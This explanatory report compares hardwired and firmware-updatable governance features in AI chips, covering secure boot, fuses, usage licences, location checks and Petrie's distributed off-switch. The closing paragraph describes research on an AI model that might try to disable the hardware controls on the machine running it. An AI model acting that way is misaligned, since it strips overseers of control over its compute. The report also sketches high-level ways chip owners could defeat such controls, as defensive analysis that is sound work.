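# Hardwired versus firmware-updatable governance features in AI chips

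## AI chips, firmware and the features governments want in them

A governance feature in an AI chip measures, reports or restricts the chip's use on behalf of a regulator or the parties to an agreement. A hardwired feature is built into the chip's circuits or read-only memory during manufacture, and no later instruction can change it. A firmware feature is part of the low-level code that runs the device's controllers, and the maker can normally replace that code after sale. The choice affects how easily an owner can remove the feature and whether anyone can repair it.

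Governments have turned to chips because the other inputs to AI are harder to control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas hardware is a physical good that a seller can withhold. A few firms dominate its supply, including NVIDIA in chip design and TSMC in manufacturing. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips. The United States began restricting their export to China in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from the controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New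 American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites this as a sign of official interest in such features.

### Inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic in neural networks, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Many accelerators descend from graphics processing units and are still called GPUs. An accelerator built for data centres has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, stacks of fast memory next to them, and links that carry data to other accelerators.

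Small processors called controllers surround the chip's arithmetic units. They start the chip, set its voltage and clock speed, monitor its temperature, manage its links and protect its keys. The code they run is called firmware. Someone training a model never deals with firmware directly, but the training depends on it. Firmware that sets the clock speed can slow the chip down, and firmware that starts the links can leave some of them off, which is why a regulator might want to implement a rule in firmware.

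### From design to data centre

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a specialised programming language, simulate them, and use software to turn the description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. A governance feature that needs its own circuits, such as an operation counter or a protected memory for keys, must be added at this stage. The boot ROM, a small read-only memory that holds the first instructions the chip runs, must be added then too.

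The finished layout goes to a mask shop, which makes a set of patterned plates, called masks, for the chip's layers. A foundry such as TSMC uses the masks to print the layers onto silicon wafers, which takes months. From here on, changing the circuits requires new masks and new wafers, and the chips already made keep the old design.

A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into pieces and mounts each good piece with its memory. The maker can still add a second chip at this point, or later on the circuit board, to monitor or control the first. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) allows its mechanisms to sit in either the AI chip or associated hardware.

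Factory equipment also gives each chip individual settings by programming its fuses, which are bits that can be set once and never reset. Fuses can hold the chip's identity, a secret key, and the hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key the chip uses to check its firmware. They can also switch off parts of the circuit, so the maker can sell one design as several products. A fuse setting is as permanent as a wire, but the maker can choose it months after the design is final and can vary it by chip or export market.

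Finally the maker loads the firmware, often into a memory chip on the board, and ships the product. The accelerator then spends years in a data centre, where its operator occasionally updates the firmware. Once a chip has been sold, a firmware update is the only way to add a feature inside it. A CNAS report proposed such updates as a first step, to put an early form of usage licence on exported chips. Protection against physical attack takes longer, and the report estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware adequately.

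### What the proposed features do

Five features recur in the proposals.

- A use meter counts the work that a chip does, so that a developer can report the size of a training run in a form that outsiders can check. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A usage licence is a signed message that allows a particular chip a limited amount of operation. In the offline version, the chip's work uses up the licence, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.
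- A location check times a short exchange of messages between the chip and a server at a known place. No signal outruns light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. CNAS considers this enough to confirm that a chip is outside China without revealing exactly where it is.
- A networking limit allows high-speed communication among only a set number of chips. It caps the size of the cluster that can train one model, while leaving each chip at full speed for smaller jobs.
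- Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it is running. The other features lean on it, because a meter reading is worth little to someone who cannot tell what code produced it.

Engineers could build many of these features in either fixed circuits or firmware. O'Gara and colleagues accept that researchers cannot yet foresee which uses governments will want, so they place a high value on mechanisms that are adjustable later. CNAS likewise asks that the exporter be able to update the parameters of the networking limit, so that the policy does not lock in one approach to AI development for a whole generation of hardware.

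### How a chip tells true firmware from false

Firmware that the maker can replace is also firmware that an attacker can try to replace. Chip designers guard against this with hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. To sign a file, the maker computes a signature from its hash using the private key of a key pair, which the maker keeps secret. Anyone who has only the public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one.

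A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is 7, and a new firmware file has the hash 5. The maker raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature, which the maker sends with the file. The chip computes the file's hash itself and gets 5. It then raises the signature to the power 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. Because this matches the hash, the chip loads the file.

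Suppose the chip's owner edits the file to remove a use meter, and the edited file has the hash 6. The old signature still yields 5, so the chip finds a mismatch and refuses the file. To sign the edited version, the owner would need the private key, which is easy to work out in this example because 33 is obviously 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a number that large on existing computers.

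Secure boot applies this check every time the chip starts. The boot ROM runs first. It compares the hash of the public key with the value in the fuses, uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of firmware, and runs that piece only if the signature is valid. The first piece then checks the next. The boot ROM and the fuses together serve as the root of trust, which the other checks assume works correctly and cannot test.

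A signature check alone doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware, because the old file's signature remains valid. Suppose version 4 has a flaw that lets an owner switch off the meter, and version 5 fixes it. The owner could restore the flaw by reinstalling version 4. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only rise. After the update to version 5, the counter stands at 5, and the chip rejects any file with a lower version number. The maker's signature covers the version number, so the owner cannot change it without invalidating the signature. None of these checks tests the quality of the code, so the chip will still load a file full of mistakes if the right key signed it.

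### The owner as adversary

Makers of ordinary devices already use all of these techniques. CNAS cites Google, which verifies remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications. Google owns the chips that its security system protects, so it wants to know about tampering and has every reason to install a repair.

The attacker trying to defeat a governance feature may be the chip's owner, who keeps the chip in a private building for years, can take it apart, and may gain a great deal from succeeding. Some owners of phones and games consoles also want to get round restrictions, but few have the budget of a large company or a state. CNAS warns that firms do not typically design the commercial versions of these mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Its report therefore distinguishes between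 minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests that it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks where inspectors can visit from time to time.

People have a real incentive to defeat governance features, at least where export controls apply. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Any such figure is uncertain, and this one covers evasion of customs rules, since the chips had no governance features. Still, smugglers have shown some determination. In a case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

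An owner can also keep a looser limit on an AI chip by not installing the update that tightens it. Signatures and rollback protection don't prevent this, because they block unauthorized or older firmware but can't make the owner install new firmware. CNAS proposes adding a security module that stops the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date.

Should chip makers fix governance features in silicon or put them in firmware? An owner can hardly remove features fixed in silicon, but nobody can correct them either. The maker can repair firmware but must defend it against false updates. If a design combines the two, which parts belong in the fixed core, and who should hold the keys to the rest?

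### What is in use today

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a governance feature in wide use on AI chips, and most of it runs outside the chip. NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. The customer installs a program on the host computer, and it sends data on use, configuration and errors to a cloud service. The program can read the GPU's state but cannot alter it. NVIDIA said in the same announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

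The part that depends on the chip is an integrity check, which NVIDIA runs daily or on demand. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with certificates held on the device. A remote NVIDIA service then compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On the older Hopper chips, the software still collects data, but without attestation.

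The location function gives only a rough position. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, the software estimates position from the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as looking up an internet address. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such timing methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. These methods also cannot show who is using a chip, which matters when the user rents it from another country.

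On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The software then covered just over 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number in the smuggling estimate. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the GPU generations covered, or explain what would happen to operators that declined. Some buyers have reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at one hardware supplier said his firm would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped its customers win approval. Three days after the announcement, NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that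 no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

NVIDIA set this requirement itself, and no US statute yet mandates it. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the act had cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill but had not become law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which would accept a mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or even periodic on-site audits.

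## What it means for a feature to be hardwired

In the strict sense, a feature is hardwired only if nobody, not even the chip's maker, can change it after manufacture by sending the chip data of any kind. Changing it requires making a different chip or cutting into the existing one. How close a feature comes to this standard depends on who can change it, at what stage of the chip's life, and at what cost.

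Different parts of a chip become fixed at different times. Designers can put a rule in logic circuits, read-only memory, fuses set at the factory, fuses that can still be set in the field, signed firmware with rollback protection, or ordinary software, listed here from most to least permanent.

### Circuits and read-only memory

A logic circuit stores a rule as an arrangement of transistors and wires. To enforce a cap on the number of chips in a cluster, for example, one circuit counts the connected chips and another compares the count with the cap. A row of wires encodes the cap, with each wire permanently connected to either the supply voltage (a 1) or ground (a 0). Only the designer can change that row, by paying for new masks.

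The delay in replacing a faulty circuit may be a bigger problem than the price of new masks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding new circuits to all leading accelerator designs would take roughly one to four years. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a corrected circuit spreads at the same pace, it would take about four to eight years to displace the faulty one.

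The rule stays in the chip when the power is cut, but the number in the counter is lost. An owner could therefore reset a meter that counts upward by unplugging the chip, unless the chip also wrote the total to permanent memory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a counter that counts down instead. The allowance is 0 when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. Cutting the power erases whatever allowance the owner had left, so it doesn't help them get around the limit.

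Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents are set by the masks used to make the chip. Each bit is a connection that is either present or absent. A processor reads the bits as instructions or data, so a designer can write a rule as a short program instead of building a circuit for it. The contents survive a loss of power and are as hard to change as the chip's logic circuits. Petrie's design stores the licensing authority's public key in mask ROM because someone could write the wrong key into fuses after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

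Some read-only memory (ROM) accepts corrections. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes an open-source root of trust with two ROMs. Nobody can patch the base ROM, so its designers keep it simple and aim to verify it completely. The other ROM holds start-up steps that differ from chip to chip, and it accepts signed patches stored in fuses. When the processor fetches an instruction from a patched address, a circuit supplies a replacement from working memory, leaving the ROM's own bits unchanged. The design must allow at least 32 replacements, each covering 4 to 32 bytes.

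No patch is active when the chip starts, so the base ROM has to check and load the patches at every start. OpenTitan expects makers to install most of them at the factory and advises against relying on patches in the field. A regulator who knows that a governance rule is "in ROM" therefore also needs to know whether the ROM has a patching circuit and who holds the key to it.

### Fuses

A fuse bit starts at 0 and can change to 1 but not back. NVIDIA's *Jetson Linux Developer Guide*, for the company's small embedded computers, gives the example of a fuse value of 1, which can become 3 or 5 but not 4. Changing it to 4, which is 100 in binary, would require the last bit to return to 0.

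Because a burnt fuse can't be restored, the way a limit is encoded in fuses determines whether a regulator can later raise it or lower it. If four fuses store a cluster cap of 8 as the binary number 1000, burning more of them can raise the cap to anything from 9 to 15 but can never lower it. If the chip instead starts with a cap of 64 and halves it for each burnt fuse, burning can only lower the cap. The designer has to choose between these encodings before the chip is made.

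A factory fuse meets the definition of hardwired once it is locked against further burning. Until then, anyone able to issue a burn command can still alter it. On Jetson devices, burning the production-mode fuse blocks later writes, but according to a reply in *Data encryption using secure boot and odm_reserved fuse in Jetson Nano* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reserved group stays programmable until a separate lock fuse is burned. NVIDIA also burns some version-control fuses on its own production line, and no software can program those.

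Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Under its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024), the maker burns the hash of its public key into fuses during manufacture. Other fuses can still be burned in the field, including those for the owner's key, revoked signing keys and the minimum firmware version. Chips must require authorisation before burning a fuse in the field, because an attacker could otherwise do permanent damage.

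CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes a version counter that burns one more fuse at each step, so a counter with 32 fuses can go no higher than 32. If a release raises the minimum by mistake, nobody can lower it, and the maker has to issue firmware with a high enough number. Caliptra also has a fuse that permanently turns off rollback protection when burned. The specification forbids burning it on production devices.

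Fuses keep their values without power. Chips commonly copy these values into faster temporary storage at start-up, as Microchip's *Holding Registers* describes for one of the company's products. The copy disappears when the power goes off, and the chip makes a new one at the next start.

### Firmware and software

Signed firmware usually sits in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The owner may be able to write to that memory, but with secure boot, whoever holds the signing key still controls which firmware runs. Changing firmware also takes less time than making a new chip. Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that developers could write a robust usage licence in firmware in about six months.

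A chip switches from fixed to changeable code during start-up. NCC Group (2023), a security firm that reviewed Caliptra, listed three layers: an unchangeable mask ROM, a small program called the first mutable code, and the firmware that runs afterwards. A rule in either of the last two can be changed, even though start-up begins in a permanent ROM.

Rollback protection leaves the owner some choice of firmware version. In Caliptra's scheme, a chip can run version 10 while its minimum stays at 7, which lets the owner go back to versions 7, 8 or 9. Makers may want this in case a new release causes problems. A governance rule is therefore only as strict as the loosest signed version at or above the minimum.

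Memory called ROM can be rewritable. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a separate security device that checks the "GPU firmware ROM" before the GPU starts and provides rollback protection. That ROM must be rewritable, since a chip whose firmware never changed would not need rollback protection.

Ordinary software, such as a driver or a monitoring program on the host computer, is the least permanent grade. It stays on disk when the power goes off, but an owner with administrator rights can edit or delete it in minutes. The part of Fleet Intelligence that collects data on the host is in this grade. A rule in ordinary software works only if the owner wants to comply, unless something more permanent checks that the software is still running.

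### Mechanism, parameter and decision

Few features belong entirely to one grade, because a feature's mechanism, parameters and decision can each be fixed or changeable independently of the others. The mechanism is the procedure the feature follows, the parameters are the numbers and keys that the procedure uses, and the decision is the judgement the feature carries out in a particular case.

Caliptra's rollback protection shows the difference between a mechanism, its parameter and the decision to change that parameter. The mechanism is code in ROM that compares the firmware's version number with a minimum version. The parameter is that minimum, which is stored in fuses and can still be raised. The people who release the firmware decide whether to raise it, and they can do so years after the chip is sold.

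A cluster cap can also be split between hardware and firmware. Its designer can build the counting circuit into silicon and keep the cap in firmware, which would give the exporter the adjustable limit that CNAS wants. NVIDIA instead fixed the limit before sale in the reduced-link chips it made for China after the 2022 controls. But an adjustable limit helps only while the circuit measures the right thing. If regulators shifted their focus from links to memory, no setting of the cap could implement the new rule.

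The public key a chip trusts is the most important parameter, because it determines who can make the decision. Petrie's 2025 design fixes the key in mask ROM. His 2024 design puts the regulator's key in firmware signed by the chip maker, so the maker could replace that key by releasing new firmware.

### Cases that blur the line

If a maker installs signed firmware on its chips and then destroys the signing key, nobody can sign a replacement, so the firmware is in effect hardwired even though it sits in rewritable memory. For this to work, the maker must destroy every copy of every key that the chip accepts and raise the minimum version far enough to exclude all earlier releases, so that the owner can't switch between releases. Even then, an outsider can check how a circuit is wired by examining a sample of chips, but can't confirm that no copy of a key survives. A future method of forging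 signatures would also make the firmware changeable again.

A chip keeps running under its last rule if its firmware signing key is destroyed, but a chip that needs regular licences halts once it uses up its allowance and no one can issue more. Petrie warns that destroying all the keys that sign licences for his off-switch would permanently stop the chips from working.

Petrie would build that off-switch from thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Its mechanism and key are hardwired, but the issuer can change its licensing policy without changing the hardware. Each licence is issued in response to a new random number from the chip, so the issuer decides each time whether the chip may continue. The circuit can enforce only one kind of decision, whether to let the chip run for a further number of operations. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose would enforce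 a wider range of rules, which approved parties could replace.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a block of general-purpose logic whose connections depend on stored settings. Engineers can embed one in an otherwise fixed chip and change its circuit after sale by loading new settings. Many FPGAs lose their settings when the power goes off and reload them at each start. The block is hardware, but the permanence of a rule built into it depends on which settings the chip accepts. If the chip accepts only signed settings, the rule is as changeable as signed firmware, and if it accepts any settings, the rule is as weak as ordinary software.

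### Hardware that accepts patches

Researchers have designed programmable blocks of this kind to correct or update finished chips. *Phoenix* (Sarangi, Tiwari and Torrellas, 2006) began with the published defect lists of ten processors from AMD, Intel, IBM and Motorola, each listing 18 to 103 design defects. Of the serious defects, 69% arose when a fairly simple combination of signals was active at the same time.

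Phoenix adds small programmable switches that tap about 200 signals. When the maker discovers a defect, it sends out a file of up to about one kilobyte that programs the switches to detect the harmful combination of signals. When that combination occurs, the chip discards the instructions in progress and tries them again, sometimes with one of the signals turned off. Sarangi and colleagues estimated that this would take 0.05% of the chip's area, add 0.48% more wires and cause negligible slowdown. They calculated that Phoenix could detect the whole 69% and recover by itself from 63% of those, or about 43% of all serious defects. For five further processors, which they had not used to size the hardware, the figures were 65% for detection and 39% for recovery. These results come from defect lists and area models, since the team did not manufacture a chip.

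In Phoenix, the operating system loads the file into the switches. This works when the owner wants a repair, but an owner who didn't want a governance rule could remove it the same way. A regulator would therefore need the chip to check the file's signature before accepting it.

Nath, Ray and colleagues, in *System-on-Chip Security Architecture and CAD Framework for Hardware Patch*, put security rules into programmable hardware. Each rule consists of a time, a condition and an action. One rule bars input and output devices from protected memory while the processor is in a high-security mode. Circuits around each component report events to a central engine that applies the rules. The maker can reprogram this engine after sale.

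The team compared an engine built from an embedded FPGA with a small processor that ran the same ten rules as code. The FPGA took 0.19 microseconds, compared with 1.04 for the processor, and used a fifth of the energy, but it needed almost 50% more area. It added 30.74% to the area of a small model chip, and the team estimated that it would add 4.26% to Apple's A6 and 3.49% to Qualcomm's Snapdragon 800, both commercial phone processors. The percentage is lower on larger chips because the added hardware stays at about four square millimetres. On an H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, the same hardware would take up around half a percent, although an accelerator might need a larger engine to watch more signals.

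Other designs have no central engine. *Theoretical Patchability Quantification for IP-Level Hardware Patching Designs* (2023) describes programmable blocks at the edge of each component that monitor the component's signals and override them when it behaves incorrectly. With either layout, designers must choose before manufacture which signals the programmable part can observe and control, so a later rule that depends on any other signal would require a new chip.

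### Where the proposed features fall

Most of the proposed governance features combine several grades. For some of them the designer still has a choice.

| Feature | Mechanism | Parameters | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use meter | Logic circuits or signed firmware | Reporting threshold, set by law outside the chip | Regulator, after each report |
| Usage licence in security blocks | Logic circuits | Public key in mask ROM; allowance in each licence | Licence issuer, at each renewal |
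| Usage licence in firmware | Signed firmware | Public key in signed firmware; allowance in each licence | Licence issuer, at each renewal |
| Location check | Signed firmware on the chip; timing software on a server | Chip's key in factory fuses; longest permitted delay on the server | Server operator, at each check |
| Networking limit | Logic circuits or signed firmware | Cap in factory fuses, or in signed firmware if the exporter is to adjust it | Exporter, once before sale or at each update |
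| Attestation | Mask ROM for the first measurement; signed firmware for later ones | Chip's secret in factory fuses; reference values on a server | Whoever checks the statement, each time |

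## The case for hardwiring: an owner who holds the chip

The argument for fixing a governance feature in silicon starts from the owner's physical possession of the chip. It has four steps:

1. The owner holds the chip and may want to remove the feature.
2. If the feature is replaceable code, the owner can remove it by getting the chip to accept different code.
3. Fixed circuits contain no code to replace, so they close that route.
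4. A feature that is supposed to bind the owner should therefore be fixed.

Today's accelerators offer little protection against tampering by their owners. RAND reported in 2024 that the security features on chips such as NVIDIA's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes this finding and adds that designers built those features for cloud services, where several customers share a machine. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

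Firmware rules restrict the owner only as long as the chip rejects unsigned and outdated firmware, so *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* rates signature checks and rollback protection as highly important. But Petrie and Aarne warn that physical interference during start-up can make a poorly protected chip accept unsigned firmware. Designers can repeat the signature check to catch such errors, but an owner who still gets past it can load firmware with all the rules removed.

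An owner can still attack a feature after hardwiring closes the update route. The first signature check at start-up is already hardwired, because it runs from the boot ROM, but it still gives an attacker a single target. A rule enforced by one fixed circuit would have the same weakness. The owner could also look for a mistake in the circuit's logic or alter the silicon. Hardwiring therefore helps only if these remaining routes are harder than the one it closes. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make them harder by repeating the check thousands of times across the chip.

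### Petrie's off-switch

The security blocks in Petrie's design work independently of one another, and each goes through the same cycle:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to 0 and generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the licence issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs each nonce with its private key and returns the result as a licence.
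4. The block checks the signature with its hardwired public key and, if it is valid, raises the allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at 0 the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

That part can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. If enough of these switches stop, the chip can no longer compute correctly.

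Keeping the chip offline doesn't help the owner, because the blocks stop working unless new licences arrive. Tampering with the controller that carries the messages doesn't help either, since each block accepts only a licence that matches its own nonce. The block stores a public key but no private key, so the owner can't extract a secret from it to forge licences.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and a random-number generator needs as few as 70 transistors. Petrie puts the total for each block at under 40,000. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

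Ansari considers this budget tight, because smartcards and payment terminals need much extra circuitry to resist the same kinds of attack. But the design could accommodate much larger blocks. At five times the size, they would take up 2.5% of the chip, or the designer could stay at 0.5% by cutting their number to 2,000.

An owner might save old licences and wait for a block to repeat a nonce. Petrie calculates the odds for a million chips whose blocks each receive two licences a day for five years, about 36 trillion licences in all. (His footnote lists 1,000 blocks per chip, but this total requires 10,000.) There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chance that a new one matches an earlier one is:

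3.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

Even if each of a chip's 10,000 blocks could try a million nonces per second, the owner would wait about 30 million years on average for one match, and that match would unlock only one block, once. This estimate assumes that the nonces are truly random. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one.

Exchanging nonces could cause trouble in data centres that have no outside connection. Each nonce is 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at every renewal. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, which is enough for only some 600 blocks, and he accepts that even this may raise fears of leaks.

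### How far repetition helps

An attacker with physical access can disturb a chip so that a check gives the wrong answer, alter its circuits, or measure it to learn the secrets it holds. Petrie mainly wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and the owner had to alter all of them, 10,000 chips would require 100 million alterations. At one minute each, one machine would need 190 years, not counting any chips ruined in the process.

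A mistake in the blocks' shared design could open all of them at once. A short formula keeps this risk separate from the risk of block-by-block attack:

P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

Here P is the chance that the attacker unlocks the chip, c is the chance that all the blocks share a usable flaw, p is the chance of defeating one block alone, and n is the number of blocks. The attacker succeeds if there is a shared flaw. Otherwise, the attacker has to defeat all n blocks separately, and the chance of doing that is pⁿ.

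Suppose the attacker is very capable and defeats any single block with a probability of 90%.

| Number of blocks | Chance of success with no shared flaw | Chance of success if a shared flaw has a 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 1% |

These probabilities are only illustrative, since there is no working prototype to attack. With these values, the first hundred blocks provide nearly all the benefit. Adding more barely changes the result, because n appears only in the second term and the first term stays at 1%.

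Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, in NASA's technical reports archive, gives the same limit as the formula: redundancy cannot bring the total chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure.

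Several kinds of failure belong in c. Every block could contain the same logical error, someone could find a way to forge the signatures, or a thief could steal the issuer's private key. An insider could also add a backdoor during design or manufacture. Ansari considers such a backdoor the most serious threat from a state, because attacking thousands of finished chips one by one would be too expensive even for a government, while a single backdoor would end up in every chip in a production run. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

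The formula also assumes that the attacker must defeat every block. Petrie says this in his introduction, but later writes that the attacker would need to disable "the majority". If a majority is enough, an attacker with a 90% chance of defeating each of 100 blocks can expect to defeat about 90, so passing 50 is almost certain. Adding blocks would make the attacker's success even more certain. If the chance per block were 10%, the probability of defeating a majority of the 100 blocks would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

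The strength of the design therefore depends on how useful a chip is when some of its blocks remain locked. Makers already sell chips with parts of the circuit switched off, so an owner may be able to work around some locked blocks. Petrie proposes that auditors check the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path data can take through the chip.

### Several designs on one chip

Since more copies of the same block can't lower c, Petrie proposes putting several different designs on each chip. Some blocks could use other signature schemes, including ones meant to withstand quantum computers. He also sketches three designs that each do without part of the original:

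- One design needs no random numbers. It makes each nonce from the block's permanent identity and a counter, and it burns one fuse-like bit for every licence. Daily licences for five years would take fewer than 2,000 bits.
- Another replaces public-key signatures with a secret key that the block shares with the issuer. This avoids the schemes most exposed to quantum computers, but it puts a secret on the chip. Each block needs its own key, so that extracting one doesn't open the rest.
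- The simplest uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer both hold the same 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random.

The design without cryptography gets weaker with each licence, because each one reveals some of the secret. After about 100 licences, an owner might know half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the other 25 or so of the 50 requested bits would take around a year at one guess per second. That estimate assumes every request contains 25 unknown bits. If each failed attempt brings a fresh request, some requests will contain mostly known bits. Across fresh requests, the owner has on average a three-in-four chance of getting each bit right. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, which means roughly 20 days of guessing. This design would be weak on its own, but it could still add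 to the attacker's work alongside the others.

If two designs each had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.01%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides the output.

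*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined 27 versions of one program, written at two universities from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. The experiment tested software, not circuits, and gives no value for c in a chip, but it suggests that 0.01% is too optimistic for two block designs, especially if both teams work from the same specification.

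The cost of writing several versions used to discourage this approach. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have begun experimenting with them again. Block designs might benefit too, although versions written by the same model could easily share the same mistakes.

Designers would also have to place the different blocks on the same paths through the chip, because if each guarded a different half, an owner who broke one might still get half a working chip. Using different blocks wouldn't help if a thief stole the keys that authorise all of them, so security would still depend on who keeps those keys.

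### Which owners call for fixed circuits

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power and helped write the 2024 RAND report, has objected that firmware or software could meet many of the aims of these hardware proposals. The objection is strong where the aim is to show what a developer has done. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do this without new chip hardware, using software that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it has loaded. The hardware signs a record of the code and data used in training, and an auditor checks the record against the developer's logs.

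The same method can't stop a developer from training another model outside the protected environment and leaving no record. To prevent that, Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the software with a usage licence in firmware, which the regulator would renew only after auditors receive evidence about the chip's use. They think software checks may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them, but they do not expect them to withstand a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

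Ansari's analysis of likely attackers also supports much of Heim's objection. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for weak firmware checks or disguise their workloads, and well-implemented secure boot can in principle defend against attacks on firmware. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can reverse-engineer a chip and alter its circuits, but they can't do this to thousands of chips. Ansari concludes that evading a feature should cost companies and private groups more than complying with it, and that tampering by a state should leave evidence inspectors can find.

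Some of the protection credited to hardwiring comes from a feature's location. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers find it much harder to interfere with signals that never leave the main chip, and that firmware running on that chip shares this advantage. A hardwired monitor on the circuit board could be easier to bypass than signed firmware inside the accelerator. Petrie's blocks are permanent and also sit among the circuits they control, so they have both advantages.

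Even so, Ansari does not consider the blocks the best option for international agreements. They are exposed across the whole chip, with no single boundary for engineers to strengthen. Ansari prefers a guarantee processor inside a protective enclosure, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. For domestic rules with cooperative operators, Ansari would adapt the performance counters that accelerators already have. Ansari classifies hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

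Fixed circuits have a clearer advantage when the attacker can reach the chip only through software. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) considers an AI model that might try to disable the controls on the machine running it. The paper proposes circuits that no software can address, which slow the chip by restricting its internal memory.

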